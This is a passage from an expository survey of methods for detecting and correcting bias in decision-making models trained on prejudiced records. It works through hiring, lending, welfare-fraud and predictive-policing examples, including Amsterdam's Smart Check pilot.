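An organisation that cannot retrain its policy can adjust the decisions as the policy makes them. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, multiply the original chance of each action by a factor that depends on fairness:

π′(a) ∝ π(a) × exp(Q(a)/β)

Here Q(a) estimates how much action a would contribute to a fair distribution of benefits, and a smaller β makes the adjustment stronger. If a policy chooses one action 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and the second action's factor is three times as large, the probabilities become 75% and 25%. A small additional network learns Q from trial runs of the original policy. The network needs a running total of what each party has received, because the fair choice depends on who has received less so far.

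Siddique and colleagues tested this only in simulated environments. In one, an agent harvests four crops, and fairness means a balanced harvest. Adjusting one policy raised its total reward from 700 to 804, but the reward from the least-harvested crop was still only 0.03. A policy trained for fairness from the start got 52 from its least-harvested crop and 483 in total. The adjustment probably did little for the least-harvested crop because multiplying a chance close to zero leaves it there. In a simulation of sea otters and the abalone they eat, the adjusted policies kept the two populations more balanced than the policies trained for fairness did. Neither test involved groups of people or a record of past decisions.

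A single decision such as hiring allows a simpler adjustment. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, which introduced that criterion, also proposed giving each group its own cutoff, with a lottery for borderline cases if necessary. The employer chooses the cutoffs so that the same share of qualified people passes in each group. This needs only the policy's scores, the labels and each person's group, and takes almost no computing. But the record determines who counts as qualified, so the adjustment could go wrong if the record is biased.

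### When a constraint recovers the right policy

Blum and Stangl (2019) prove in *Recovering from Biased Data* that a program trained under an equal-opportunity constraint can sometimes learn the right policy even from a badly biased record. A small change to the worked example shows how.

Fair recruiters would hire 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones in both groups. Suppose the real recruiters treated A this way but turned away half the people they should have hired from B, regardless of qualification. The record then shows hiring rates of 40% for B's qualified applicants and 10% for the rest. The employer wants the yes-or-no rule that best matches what fair recruiters would have done, which is to hire everyone who is qualified. It can only compare rules with the record:

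| Rule | Disagreements with the record | Equal opportunity on the record |
|---|---|---|
| Hire qualified people from A only | 450 | No |
| Hire all qualified people | 550 | Yes |
| Hire nobody | 750 | Yes |
| Hire everybody | 1,250 | Yes |

A program that only minimizes disagreements will choose the first rule and hire nobody from B. That rule selects 80% of the people the recruiters hired from A and none of those they hired from B, so the constraint excludes it. The rule that hires all qualified people selects 80% of the recorded hires in both groups. It has the fewest disagreements of the rules that satisfy the constraint, so the program finds the right policy without anyone identifying the wrongful rejections.

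In general, let r be B's share of the population and η the rate at which even the best rule is wrong. Let β₊ and β₋ be the chances that a member of B who deserves a yes or a no, respectively, appears in the record, and let ν be the chance that a yes has become a no. The constraint works if

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0

The first condition ensures that the best rule beats hiring nobody, and the second that it beats hiring everybody. In the example, the left-hand sides are 0.2 and 0.7. If B makes up no more than a third of the population and the best rule errs less than a quarter of the time, both conditions hold however severe the bias is, unless it removes or relabels everyone. A larger group A helps because its accurate records keep the program from choosing a worse rule.

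In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma and Deshpande (2023) confirm that these conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. They also extend the result to cases where the best rule is wrong more often about some people than others, provided the groups are still equally qualified overall.

Similar constraints can fail on the same data. Equalized odds also compares selection rates among the people the recruiters rejected. In the example, the right rule would hire 20% of A's recorded rejections and 40% of B's, because many of B's rejections were mistakes, so equalized odds would exclude that rule. Demographic parity can fail when people are missing from the records. If qualified people originally made up half of each group, but half of B's qualified applicants were missing from the records, the right rule would select half of A's records but only a third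 of B's. Another option is to give B's recorded hires more weight until they make up the same share of B's total as A's hires do of A's. Blum and Stangl show that this works if people are either missing or mislabelled, but can fail if both happen.

The theorem also requires fair decisions to favour the same share of each group, which Blum and Stangl say may not be realistic in all settings. In the variant with reformed recruiters and 300 qualified applicants in B, hiring all qualified people would select 80% of A's recorded hires and 63% of B's. The constraint would therefore exclude the right rule even though the record contains no prejudice.

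### When a group stays behind after the adjustment

*Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) reports a much less hopeful result for records that past decision-makers have filtered. Suppose that groups A and B each include 200 people who would repay a loan, 100 with long credit histories and 100 with short ones. A bank lent to all 200 in group A. In group B, it lent to all 100 with long histories but only 20 with short ones.

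The bank now adopts a policy that approves people from B only if they have long histories. In the records, this approves 100 of the 120 people from B who repaid, or 83%. To match this rate, the bank approves everyone from A with a long history and two-thirds of those with short histories, which covers 83% of the people from A who repaid. The policy passes the equal opportunity test on the records, but among everyone who would repay, it approves 83% of A and only 50% of B.

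Kallus and Zhou prove that this can happen more generally when past screening was harsher on one group. The people from that group who got through tend to have higher scores than those who did not, so a cutoff that looks right for them is too strict for the rest of the group. In their simulation of 100,000 loan applicants, cutoffs adjusted using data on past loans were always too high for the disadvantaged group. The proof concerns how the group compares with others after the adjustment, and does not show that the adjustment made the group worse off.

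They also trained a model on New York's stop-and-frisk records to choose whom to search for weapons, and set the cutoffs so that it would target 11% of innocent people in every racial group in the records. For the city as a whole, they estimated that it would target 11% of innocent white people, 14% of Black people, 15% of Black Hispanic people and 20% of white Hispanic people. Equalizing the error rates in the police's records therefore left an estimated gap of up to 9 points across the city's population.

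These estimates come from reweighting the records to match the city's population by race and precinct. They assume that, within each precinct and racial group, the people police stopped resembled everyone else. This is doubtful because officers are supposed to stop people for suspicious behaviour, so the direction of the gaps is more believable than their exact size.

### The assumption that divides the two results

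Both results can be true because they describe different kinds of mistreatment. Blum and Stangl assume that the recruiters' prejudice removes or mislabels B's deserving applicants regardless of their other characteristics, so those who remain are representative of all B's deserving applicants. Sharma and Deshpande prove that any policy will therefore select the same share of deserving people on the biased record as on an accurate one, so an equal-opportunity test gives the right answer. In Kallus and Zhou's setting, a person's chance of entering the record depends on the same characteristics that the policy uses. If the bank had lent to 60 people from B with long histories and 60 with short ones, the record would still contain 120 repaid loans, but the test would have shown the true approval rate of 50%.

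The original worked example falls in between. Among the people from B who should have been hired by A's standard, the recruiters rejected 37.5% of the qualified and 50% of the unqualified. The share of qualified people among B's recorded hires is therefore slightly higher than it should be, and a rule of hiring all qualified people selects 83% of B's recorded hires, compared with 80% of A's. To pass the test with the fewest disagreements, the program would turn away 20 of B's 500 qualified applicants. Its decisions would still be somewhat unfair, but far less so than those in the record.

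Kallus and Zhou's assumption seems more realistic for lending and hiring, because screening is meant to treat people differently according to what is in their files. Blum and Stangl's assumption fits prejudice that ignores the file, such as a recruiter who throws away every second application from B.

The bank can correct the problem if it kept the files of the people it turned down. If it screened borrowers and non-borrowers alike, the files show that it lent to everyone from B with a long history but only a fifth of those with a short one. Inverse weighting counts each repaid short-history loan five times, which gives 100 + 20 × 5 = 200 people who would repay. On the reweighted record, the policy approves 50% of them, so the bank can see the gap and lower B's cutoff. Kallus and Zhou prove that this works when past decisions depended only on recorded information. If the loan officers also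 relied on private impressions, the scores themselves may be wrong, as in bias reversal.

Reweighting does not help when the label is the recruiters' own decision. Every applicant then has a label, so there are no missing outcomes to reconstruct, and the files do not show which labels are wrong.

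## Correcting the labels and collecting new ones

An employer whose only labels are its recruiters' decisions needs to estimate what fair recruiters would have decided. The easiest way is to make an assumption about how prejudice affected the decisions. The other remedies take more work because they require information that the employer's files do not contain.

### Assuming a fair label behind the recorded one

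Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, assume that every case has an unbiased label, and that past decision-makers tried to be accurate but favoured some groups. Formally, the recorded labels are as close to the unbiased ones as a given amount of bias allows, with closeness measured by KL-divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. When the fairness measure is demographic parity, this implies that the bias multiplied the odds of a favourable decision by the same factor for everyone in a group.

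To undo this, the employer doesn't need to know the factor in advance. It trains a policy, measures the gap, gives more weight to B's hires and less to B's rejections, and trains again, until the gap closes. In the original worked example, this happens when each hire from B counts three times as much as each rejection:

- qualified applicants from B: (250 × 3) / (250 × 3 + 250) = 75%
- unqualified applicants from B: (50 × 3) / (50 × 3 + 450) = 25%

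The policy now hires 50% of B, the same as A. But fair recruiters would have hired 80% of the qualified and 20% of the unqualified, so 25 qualified people from B are still rejected while 25 unqualified ones are hired in their place. The assumption is slightly wrong here, because the recruiters divided the odds of being hired by 4 for B's qualified applicants and by 2.25 for its unqualified ones, and no single factor can reverse both.

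Even so, reweighting gives a better result than deleting the 200 excess rejections, and it doesn't require finding them. Jiang and Nachum also see a legal advantage over relabelling, since reweighting changes no labels and a court might regard changed labels as falsified data.

They tested the method on handwritten digits, where they knew the true labels. They changed 20% of the training labels to "2", whatever the picture showed, and set 10% as the correct share of 2s. With the correction, accuracy against the true labels was 96.2%, compared with 88.2% without it and 97.9% for a model trained on the true labels. On the Adult income data, the method cut the demographic parity gap from 0.117 to 0.004, but the error rate, measured against the recorded labels, rose from 14.2% to 16.5%.

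In *FAIRLABEL*, Sengamedu and Pham assume instead that the favoured majority's labels show how everyone should have been treated. They train a model on the majority group alone and apply it to the minority group. Where the model predicts a yes and the record has a no, the method changes the label to yes. An optional second stage changes favourable labels in the majority group to unfavourable ones.

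In the worked example, a model trained on A with a 50% cutoff would predict "hired" for every qualified applicant. It would therefore change all 250 rejections of qualified people from B to hires, although fair recruiters would still have rejected 100 of them. A policy that imitated the new record would hire 100% of qualified people from B and 80% of those from A. Sengamedu and Pham suggest tuning the cutoff to equalize the groups' overall rates, but their test on criminal reoffending also seems to have overcorrected. The ratio of favourable predictions for Black and white defendants went from 0.62 to 1.16, where 1 means equal rates.

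On artificial data with known errors, they report a correct flip rate of 86.7%, compared with 71.9% for a model trained on both groups. It also made more wrong flips. They call the task "inherently ill-posed" and acknowledge that nobody can calculate these rates on real data.

The reason is that different histories can leave the same files. Suppose the files show that the recruiters hired 80% of qualified people from A and 50% of those from B. Prejudiced recruiters could have produced those figures. So could fair recruiters who gave everyone a sound test that more people from B failed, if nobody recorded the scores. Any calculation on the files gives the same answer in both cases, so the employer cannot use it to find out which one happened. Jiang and Nachum's method would close the gap either way, because it assumes that the true labels satisfy the chosen fairness measure.

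### Measuring the prejudice with matched applicants

An audit study can distinguish the two cases. Researchers send out invented applications that match in every respect except the protected attribute, so any systematic difference in the responses must come from how people react to that attribute.

In *The Illusion of Fairness*, Sariola, Button and colleagues (2026) used the results of an earlier audit of age discrimination as training data. The auditors had sent 40,208 CVs to 13,371 openings for shop, office, cleaning and security jobs in 11 US cities. Employers called back 19% of the applicants aged about 30, and 14% of those aged about 50 or 65. The groups were equally good by design, so fair employers would have called them back at the same rate. Switching about 408 callback labels in each group would make the rates equal.

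The audit gives the number of labels to change but not which ones. Sariola and colleagues trained a model to predict each applicant's chance of a callback at either age, and treated the difference as the effect of age on that person. They then cancelled callbacks for the younger applicants whose age seemed to have helped most, and added callbacks for older ones. (The printed algorithm chooses the older applicants for whom age mattered least, although the explanation calls for those for whom it mattered most. This may be a misprint.)

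They compared this repair with a simpler, common fix, which deletes older applicants' rejections at random until the callback rates match. The main fairness measure was the gap in false positive rates. A false positive is an applicant labelled "no callback" whom the policy would call back. In the table, a positive gap favours younger applicants.

| Training record | Labels used for testing | Gap |
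|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Recorded | 3.8 points |
| Older applicants' rejections deleted | Recorded | −3.1 points |
| Older applicants' rejections deleted | Repaired | 4.2 points |
| Repaired | Repaired | 1.7 points |

The two middle rows describe policies trained in the same way but tested on different labels. Deletion seems to have overcorrected, making the policy favour older people, when the test uses the recorded labels, but the policy still favours younger people when the test uses the repaired labels. The gap on the repaired labels was 9.5 points with a neural network in place of a random forest.

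An example from the paper shows why the measure is so sensitive. Suppose a policy would call back 30 of 100 rejected younger people and 20 of 100 rejected older people, a gap of 10 points. Now suppose 20 other younger people got callbacks they should not have had, and 20 of the rejected older people deserved callbacks. The policy would call back 15 people from each of these two groups. With corrected labels, the false positive rates for the same policy are 45/120 for the young and 5/80 for the old, a gap of 31 points.

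More prejudice in the record made standard testing more misleading. When Sariola and colleagues removed older applicants' callbacks until the original gap between age groups had roughly doubled, the deletion policy scored −3.8 points on the recorded labels and 13.3 on the repaired ones. They also altered the data so that 90% of younger applicants and 10% of older ones spoke Spanish, a skill employers like. The neural network then scored −11 points on the recorded labels and 27 on the repaired ones.

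This is a problem for removing bias by unlearning, because perfect unlearning of those rejections would only reproduce the deletion policy. However, the comparison doesn't include the unaltered policy's score on the repaired labels, so it doesn't show how much the deletions helped. The repaired labels are also estimates, and scoring against them probably overstates the performance of the policy trained on labels repaired by the same method. Sariola and colleagues stress that even an audit doesn't reveal how good an applicant really is.

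An employer could audit its own recruiters with invented applicants, matched across groups A and B. If the recruiters hired 80% of qualified applicants from A but 50% from B, and 20% of unqualified applicants from A but 10% from B, the employer could reject the innocent explanation. It could also weight B's hires by 4 for qualified applicants and 2.25 for the rest, which would reproduce A's rates exactly without identifying who was wronged. It would still have to decide whether A's standard was the right one. An audit also tests only today's recruiters, so it helps little if other people made most of the decisions in the files.

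### Restricting the policy to a rubric

Some employers know which qualities they want even if they don't trust their past judgements of them. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) use this knowledge to choose the policy's inputs and leave the labels unchanged.

Programs that read applications usually start by converting the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that captures much of its content, including clues to the applicant's sex. Isley and colleagues instead use a language model to score each application on criteria that experts consider relevant, and give the policy those scores. If the labels are biased towards men but the scores don't reveal the applicant's sex, the policy can't reproduce that bias.

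They tested this on 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20, and the researchers treated those scores as the truth. They then created biased labels by adding an average of b points to men's scores and subtracting b from women's. For a policy trained on these labels, they derive the advantage of presenting the same application as a man's:

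advantage = advantage when trained on the true scores + 2b × s

Here s is how much more likely an application seems to come from a man when its names, pronouns and similar cues are male instead of female. With ordinary embeddings, s was 0.912, and the policy trained on the true scores favoured women by 0.67 points. If b is 2.5, the formula gives men an advantage of about 3.9 points on a 16-point scale. When the top 20% of applicants were admitted, almost none of them were women.

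Removing the obvious cues before making the embeddings was not enough. Given a random man and a random woman, a model could still tell which was which 81.2% of the time, down from 99.6%.

The rubric had 396 items: 335 on academic record, 39 on letters of recommendation, 14 on essays and 8 on work history. Policies trained on it showed virtually no advantage for either sex, however biased the labels were. Of all the methods compared, they also admitted the most women and the applicants with the highest true scores. Another method averaged the policy's predictions for male and female versions of each application. This guarantees that both versions are treated equally, but it admitted fewer women and a weaker class. Isley and colleagues explain that averaging removed the 0.67-point advantage for women, which came from the embeddings rather than from favouritism by the officers.

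When the policy was given both the rubric and the embeddings, it predicted the biased labels better but the true scores worse. This fits the rule Zanger-Tishler and colleagues derived for leaving out inputs when labels are biased, and using a rubric is a practical way to follow that rule.

The test suits the method because the injected bias depended only on sex and the officers' scores reflected much the same criteria as the rubric. Isley and colleagues admit that biased labels can also distort the weight on a legitimate item. If women do more public service, labels biased against women will make public service look less valuable. A rubric that recorded evening degrees would likewise pass on the recruiters' distrust of them. Building the rubric also took a lot of work with admissions staff, and it leaves out group membership even where including it might help, as in some medical decisions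 or in affirmative action.

In the worked example, a rubric with qualification as its only item produces the blind policy, which hires 65% of qualified people from each group instead of 80%. Isley and colleagues avoid this problem by ranking applicants and filling a fixed number of places, so a label that is too harsh on everyone does no harm.

### Predicting the right thing

Sometimes a better label already exists in another file. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a widely used American program that chose patients for extra help by predicting their health-care costs. Unequal access to care keeps spending on Black patients low, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

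To estimate the size of the problem, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. According to NIHCM, an American health-care foundation, they replaced healthier white patients above the program's cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally healthy at the cutoff. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected for help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

That figure shows the result of treating equally sick people equally, not the effect of a new label. The researchers tested new labels separately, measuring how many more chronic conditions Black patients had than white patients with the same score. Working with the program's developer, they found that a label combining health and costs cut this excess by 84%.

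The bills in the training data were all correct, so there was nothing to unlearn. A standard check of the model would not have found the fault either, because the model predicted costs well. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the fault was a mismatch between what the health system wanted to know and what it measured, rather than model bias in the usual sense.

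Few remedies in this field have produced such a large improvement with so little effort, but this one depended on the health system having diagnoses as well as bills. Diagnoses have a similar weakness to bills, though probably a smaller one, because a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have illnesses that nobody has recorded. An employer is usually worse off, because it has performance records only for the people its recruiters hired.

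### Interviewing unfamiliar applicants

An organization can learn how the applicants it usually rejects would perform only by accepting some of them. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) studies a screening policy that chooses some applicants because the firm knows little about people like them.

Their data are 88,666 applications to a large American company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters interviewed about 5% of applicants, and the company hired about a tenth of those. Li and colleagues trained two policies on the applications from 2016 and 2017 and compared their choices with the recruiters' from January 2018 to April 2019. Both policies predict whether an applicant would be hired if interviewed. One simply picks the applicants with the best predictions. The other adds a bonus for unfamiliarity:

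score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × √((x − x̄)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − x̄))

where x is the applicant's list of traits, x̄ is the average list, and V measures how much past interviewees varied on those traits. Unusual applicants get larger bonuses, which shrink as the firm interviews more people like them. Suppose the only trait is having studied abroad, and 100 of 1,000 past interviewees had done so. The bonus is 19 percentage points for an applicant who studied abroad and 2 points for anyone else. After 10,000 interviews in the same proportions, the larger bonus falls to 6 points.

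| Who chooses | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Policy that follows the record | 4.2% | 32% (estimated) |
| Policy that explores | 24.3% | 27% (estimated) |

Black and Hispanic people made up about 13% of applicants. The policy that followed the record cut their share of interviews by more than half, while the exploring policy more than doubled it. Both policies chose applicants who were much more likely to be hired than those the recruiters chose.

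The hiring rates for the two policies come from inverse weighting, which would mislead if recruiters had acted on information missing from the data. Li and colleagues checked for this by comparing strict and lenient recruiters, to whom the company had assigned applications at random. If recruiters had useful private information, the strict ones should have picked better interviewees, but they did not.

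Exploration also did better than a quota. When the record-following policy had to choose each group in proportion to its share of applicants, only about 10% of its interviewees would have been hired. Li and colleagues think this is because the quota required about one Black or Hispanic interviewee per 100 applications, whether a batch contained several strong candidates or none, while the exploring policy could vary the number. Even without race, ethnicity and sex as inputs, the exploring policy gave 14% of interviews to Black and Hispanic applicants, and the quality of its choices fell only slightly. This version may be easier to defend in court because its exploration bonus doesn't use applicants' race.

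Nobody has yet shown that the policy learns as intended at this company. The study replayed old data, so the policy could learn only from applicants whom the recruiters had also interviewed, and Li and colleagues saw no sign of learning over the 16 months. In a simulation where Black applicants steadily became stronger, the exploring policy detected the change much sooner than the policy that did not explore. When the simulated quality of a minority group fell, the exploring policy selected far fewer applicants from that group.

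A more basic limit is that the label is still the company's own hiring decision. Exploration supplies outcomes for people past recruiters would have screened out, which is what the bank with only 20 short-history borrowers from B needed. But if the interviewers are prejudiced, the policy will still learn their prejudice from the larger sample. Li and colleagues accept this and claim only that their policies do better by the firm's own standards. They had performance ratings or promotion records for only a few hundred employees, too few to train on. Among those employees, the ones recruiters would have been most likely to interview were, if anything, less likely to get top ratings.

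Exploration also raises the ethical objection that the firm is experimenting on people without their consent. Some applicants get interviews partly for what the firm will learn from them, and others with better predictions lose their places. On these estimates, exploration leads to 5 fewer hires per 100 interviews than the record-following policy.

One reply is that following the record also harms people. The policy keeps turning people away because the firm turned away others like them, so the firm never learns whether that was a mistake. As Li told MIT Sloan, "you never know if you don't try." The drawback of exploring is also partly temporary, because the bonuses shrink. By the end of the study, the two policies' estimated hiring rates were essentially the same.

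This seems a good answer for job interviews, where the person chosen for the experiment gets an opportunity and loses at most some time. It is weaker for loans, because a borrower who defaults may end up worse off than if the bank had refused. It fails for police searches, because exploring would mean searching people on little suspicion to improve the data.

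## What happens when a corrected policy is put to use

Researchers tested almost every remedy described so far on old records or in simulations. Once a corrected policy is in use, new people apply and its decisions produce new records. Premise 4 is that the policy stays free of the bias under these conditions. Few organisations have checked this publicly, but the city of Amsterdam did with a welfare policy called Smart Check.

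### Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application and, if it looks doubtful, sends it to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing software to take over the first check. It hoped to investigate fewer people and find a larger share of applications with real errors.

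The city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, describes a model with 15 inputs about applicants' addresses, housing, income, assets and earlier benefits. The designers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They chose a type of model that lets staff see how it reaches each score. A score above 0.56 sent the application to an investigator, and staff still made the final decision.

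Amsterdam trained its welfare fraud model on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that investigators had labelled more than half of these cases as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on welfare. The city also admitted that the labels depended on subjective judgement.

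For its main fairness measure, the city chose the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports also calculated other measures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
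| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. The measures conflict because the groups' base rates differ. The figures imply that staff judged 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data worth investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones.

The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, without any consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship, almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The caseworkers, by contrast, more often wrongly flagged Dutch people and women.

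To correct the model, the city reweighted its training records. Among the cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one, and it did the reverse among the other cases. It made no correction for sex. In tests before the live pilot, the reweighted model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants, and it seemed more accurate than the caseworkers. But Lighthouse Reports found that two gaps had widened, both the one between full-time parents and other people and the one in the share of flags that were wrong.

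An advisory council that included welfare recipients had already asked the city to drop the project, arguing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead and ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model in 2023. (The register dates the pilot to April to July, and the reporters to June to August.)

The bias reversed in the pilot, with the model 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It led to more investigations than before, and investigators were hardly more likely to find a problem in each one. The team wanted about another year to improve the model, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a biased algorithm. The city estimated the cost at about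 €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consulting firm.

Amsterdam then went back to its caseworkers, whose bias resembled the bias that had ended the pilot. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, told the reporters that going back was also a decision, because the caseworkers' process "has characteristics like bias".

### Why did the bias reverse?

The excess investigations are the easiest part to explain. The model was trained on files in which more than half the people were worth investigating, so a cutoff of 0.56 was probably too low for ordinary applicants. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the cutoff. But a low cutoff doesn't explain why the model now disadvantaged different groups.

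The city might have fitted its correction too closely to the old data and pushed the model too far in the other direction. This could explain the result for nationality, but it is probably not the whole explanation, because the gap between men and women also reversed and the city hadn't corrected for sex. The reweighting might still have affected that gap indirectly, as it did for parents.

Chance could plausibly explain the reversal, even though a 22% gap looks large. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. It would then have wrongly flagged 80 men and, at a rate 22% higher, about 98 women. If the model treated the sexes equally, a gap at least this large would still appear by chance about one time in six. If it wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the same ratio would arise by chance only about one time in thirty. The strength of the evidence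 for a reversal therefore depends on how many people were wrongly flagged, as well as on the ratio.

The applicants may also have changed between 2021 and 2023, but a change only in the share who needed investigation doesn't explain the result. Suppose the reweighted model wrongly flagged 15% of all people in each nationality group in data with the base rates above. It would then have flagged 37% of the non-Dutch people who needed no investigation and 28% of the Dutch ones. If 90% of live applicants in both groups needed no investigation, the same error rates would have disadvantaged non-Dutch people, which is the opposite of what happened. For this explanation to hold, the mix of people within each group must also have changed, and the group totals can't show whether it did.

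Finally, the labels may be biased. If investigators find fault more readily with non-Dutch applicants, they will record some mistaken flags against them as correct, and Dutch applicants will appear to receive more of the mistaken flags. A constant bias would have affected the earlier tests too, so it can't by itself explain why the result changed. But different investigators, or the same ones judging cases with real consequences, might have applied a different standard.

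The reported results therefore explain why there were too many investigations, but not why the bias reversed. Running the original and reweighted models on the same new applicants would help explain the reversal, as long as investigators checked everyone flagged by either model. If the original model still disadvantaged non-Dutch people, the reweighting would be the likely cause, but if it now disadvantaged Dutch people too, the applicants or the investigators must have changed.

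Unlearning would not have avoided these problems, because even a perfect copy of a retrained policy would have been used with the same new applicants and the same investigators.

### How decisions make the next record

A removed bias can return through new training data. Suppose the employer in the worked example deletes its 200 unfair rejections, so that its policy recommends 71% of qualified applicants from group B. Recruiters still make the final decisions, and they turn down one in ten of those people. If the employer retrains the policy every year on the latest final decisions, the rate falls to 64%, 58%, 52% and then 47%, which is lower than before the correction. Further training can undo a correction to a language model in a similar way.

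A policy can also create a bias where its users had none. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) shows this with a model of a police force that patrols two areas. Software sends patrols to each area in proportion to its share of recorded crime. The police then add the crimes they discover to the record, and the updated record determines where they go next.

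Suppose the record starts with 60 crimes in the east of a town and 40 in the west, although the two areas actually have the same crime rate. Of the next 100 patrols, the software sends 60 east and 40 west. If one patrol in ten finds a crime, the police add 6 crimes in the east and 4 in the west. The record now shows 66 and 44, so the east still gets 60% of the patrols. More data does not correct the mistake, because the police find crimes in proportion to where they look. (With random variation, the split eventually settles at a share that depends on luck and on the starting record.)

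Now suppose patrols find a crime 20% of the time in the east and 10% in the west, and the record starts with 10 crimes in each. An accurate system would send 67% of patrols east. The table shows the average result with 100 patrols per round.

| After round | Share sent east, uncorrected | Share sent east, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 55% |
| 2 | 62% | 57% |
| 3 | 65% | 59% |
| 10 | 77% | 63% |
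| In the long run | 100% | 67% |

The uncorrected system raises the east's share of patrols above the correct level and keeps raising it. The east adds more crimes to the record both because it has more crime and because it gets more patrols, so the system counts the difference in crime twice. Ensign and colleagues prove that the same thing happens when two areas have crime rates of 10% and 11%, and that the area with the higher rate eventually gets every patrol.

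The correction is for the police to discard some of the crimes they discover, keeping each with a probability equal to the other area's share of patrols. When the east gets 57% of patrols, they keep 43% of the crimes they discover there and 57% of those they discover in the west. The new entries then reflect the crime rates, and the patrols gradually approach the right split. This method is closely related to inverse propensity weighting. Deleting records works here because the police choose which to delete by how each came to be recorded, as when all of one unfair recruiter's decisions are dropped.

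Ensign and colleagues tested the correction with data from two neighbourhoods in Oakland, California. The one with the most recorded drug crime had 609 incidents, and the other, chosen at random, had 7. Estimates of actual drug use implied much closer rates of 3.69 and 2.36 incidents a day, so patrols allocated in proportion to drug use would have gone to the first neighbourhood 61% of the time. In their simulation, that neighbourhood's share of patrols reached 100% without the correction but settled near 61% with it. They also corrected the data going into PredPol, a commercial policing program, without changing the program itself. In simulations, its predictions remained noisy but varied around the right level.

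In this model, the crimes that residents report don't depend on patrols, so they don't need the correction. Including them reduced the error but didn't eliminate it. The model also assumes that discovered and reported crimes accurately reflect actual crime. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence against this assumption and say their correction might fail if it is wrong. If officers record an offence in one area that they would ignore in another, counting patrols can't reveal the difference.

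### When a fairness rule changes the groups

A policy also affects the people it judges. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), Liu, Dean and colleagues asked what a fairness constraint does to a disadvantaged group's credit scores after one round of lending. They calculate the change in the group's average score as

Δμ = Σₓ w(x) × L(x) × Δ(x)

where w(x) is the share of the group with score x, L(x) is the chance that such a person gets a loan, and Δ(x) is the expected change in score if they do. A refusal leaves the score unchanged.

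Suppose repaying a loan raises a score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 100. Of the 400 people in Group B, 100 have a 90% chance of repaying, 100 have a 75% chance and 200 have a 25% chance. A loan then changes their scores by an average of +35, +12.5 and −62.5 points, respectively. A bank that requires an 80% chance of repayment will lend only to the 100 people with a 90% chance.

| Share of B that gets a loan | Change in B's average score |
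|---|---|
| 25% (the bank's own choice) | +8.8 |
| 50% | +11.9 |
| 69% | 0 |
| 80% | −6.9 |

Under demographic parity, if group A is much larger than group B, the bank will choose a common approval rate close to the rate that earns it the most from A. A rate of 50% helps B, but above 55% B gains less than it would without the constraint, and above 69% B's average score falls. The extra loans go mostly to people who cannot repay them.

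Equal opportunity can also help or harm. It often leads to more cautious lending than demographic parity, but it can make the bank lend to fewer people in B than it would without the constraint. This happens if the bank was already approving a larger share of reliable borrowers in B than in A, which is possible when B is very unequal internally. Liu and colleagues find that neither constraint is always better for the disadvantaged group.

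The argument for constraints is stronger when the record is biased. If the bank underestimates B's scores, it lends too little to B, and a constraint that raises B's lending rate is more likely to help. Liu and colleagues also suggest that the bank could directly choose the policy that most improves B's scores while giving up no more than a set amount of profit. That seems preferable if the bank can predict the effects of its loans, but a bank with a biased record may misjudge who will repay, and therefore whom a loan would help.

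Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, show that a fairer policy can sometimes benefit the bank as well. Lending to people just below the cutoff costs little at first, and those who repay become safer borrowers. The paper's tests on US credit scores measured each policy on the population it had created. For every policy that gave fairness little or no weight, some fairer policy did at least as well on both the bank's results and fairness, and better on at least one. This held when the bank counted gains and losses only on loans it made. If the bank measures its results by accuracy instead, they can also improve when defaults lower people's scores, because it then makes fewer mistakes in refusing them. So an improvement in the bank's results doesn't show that borrowers are better off.

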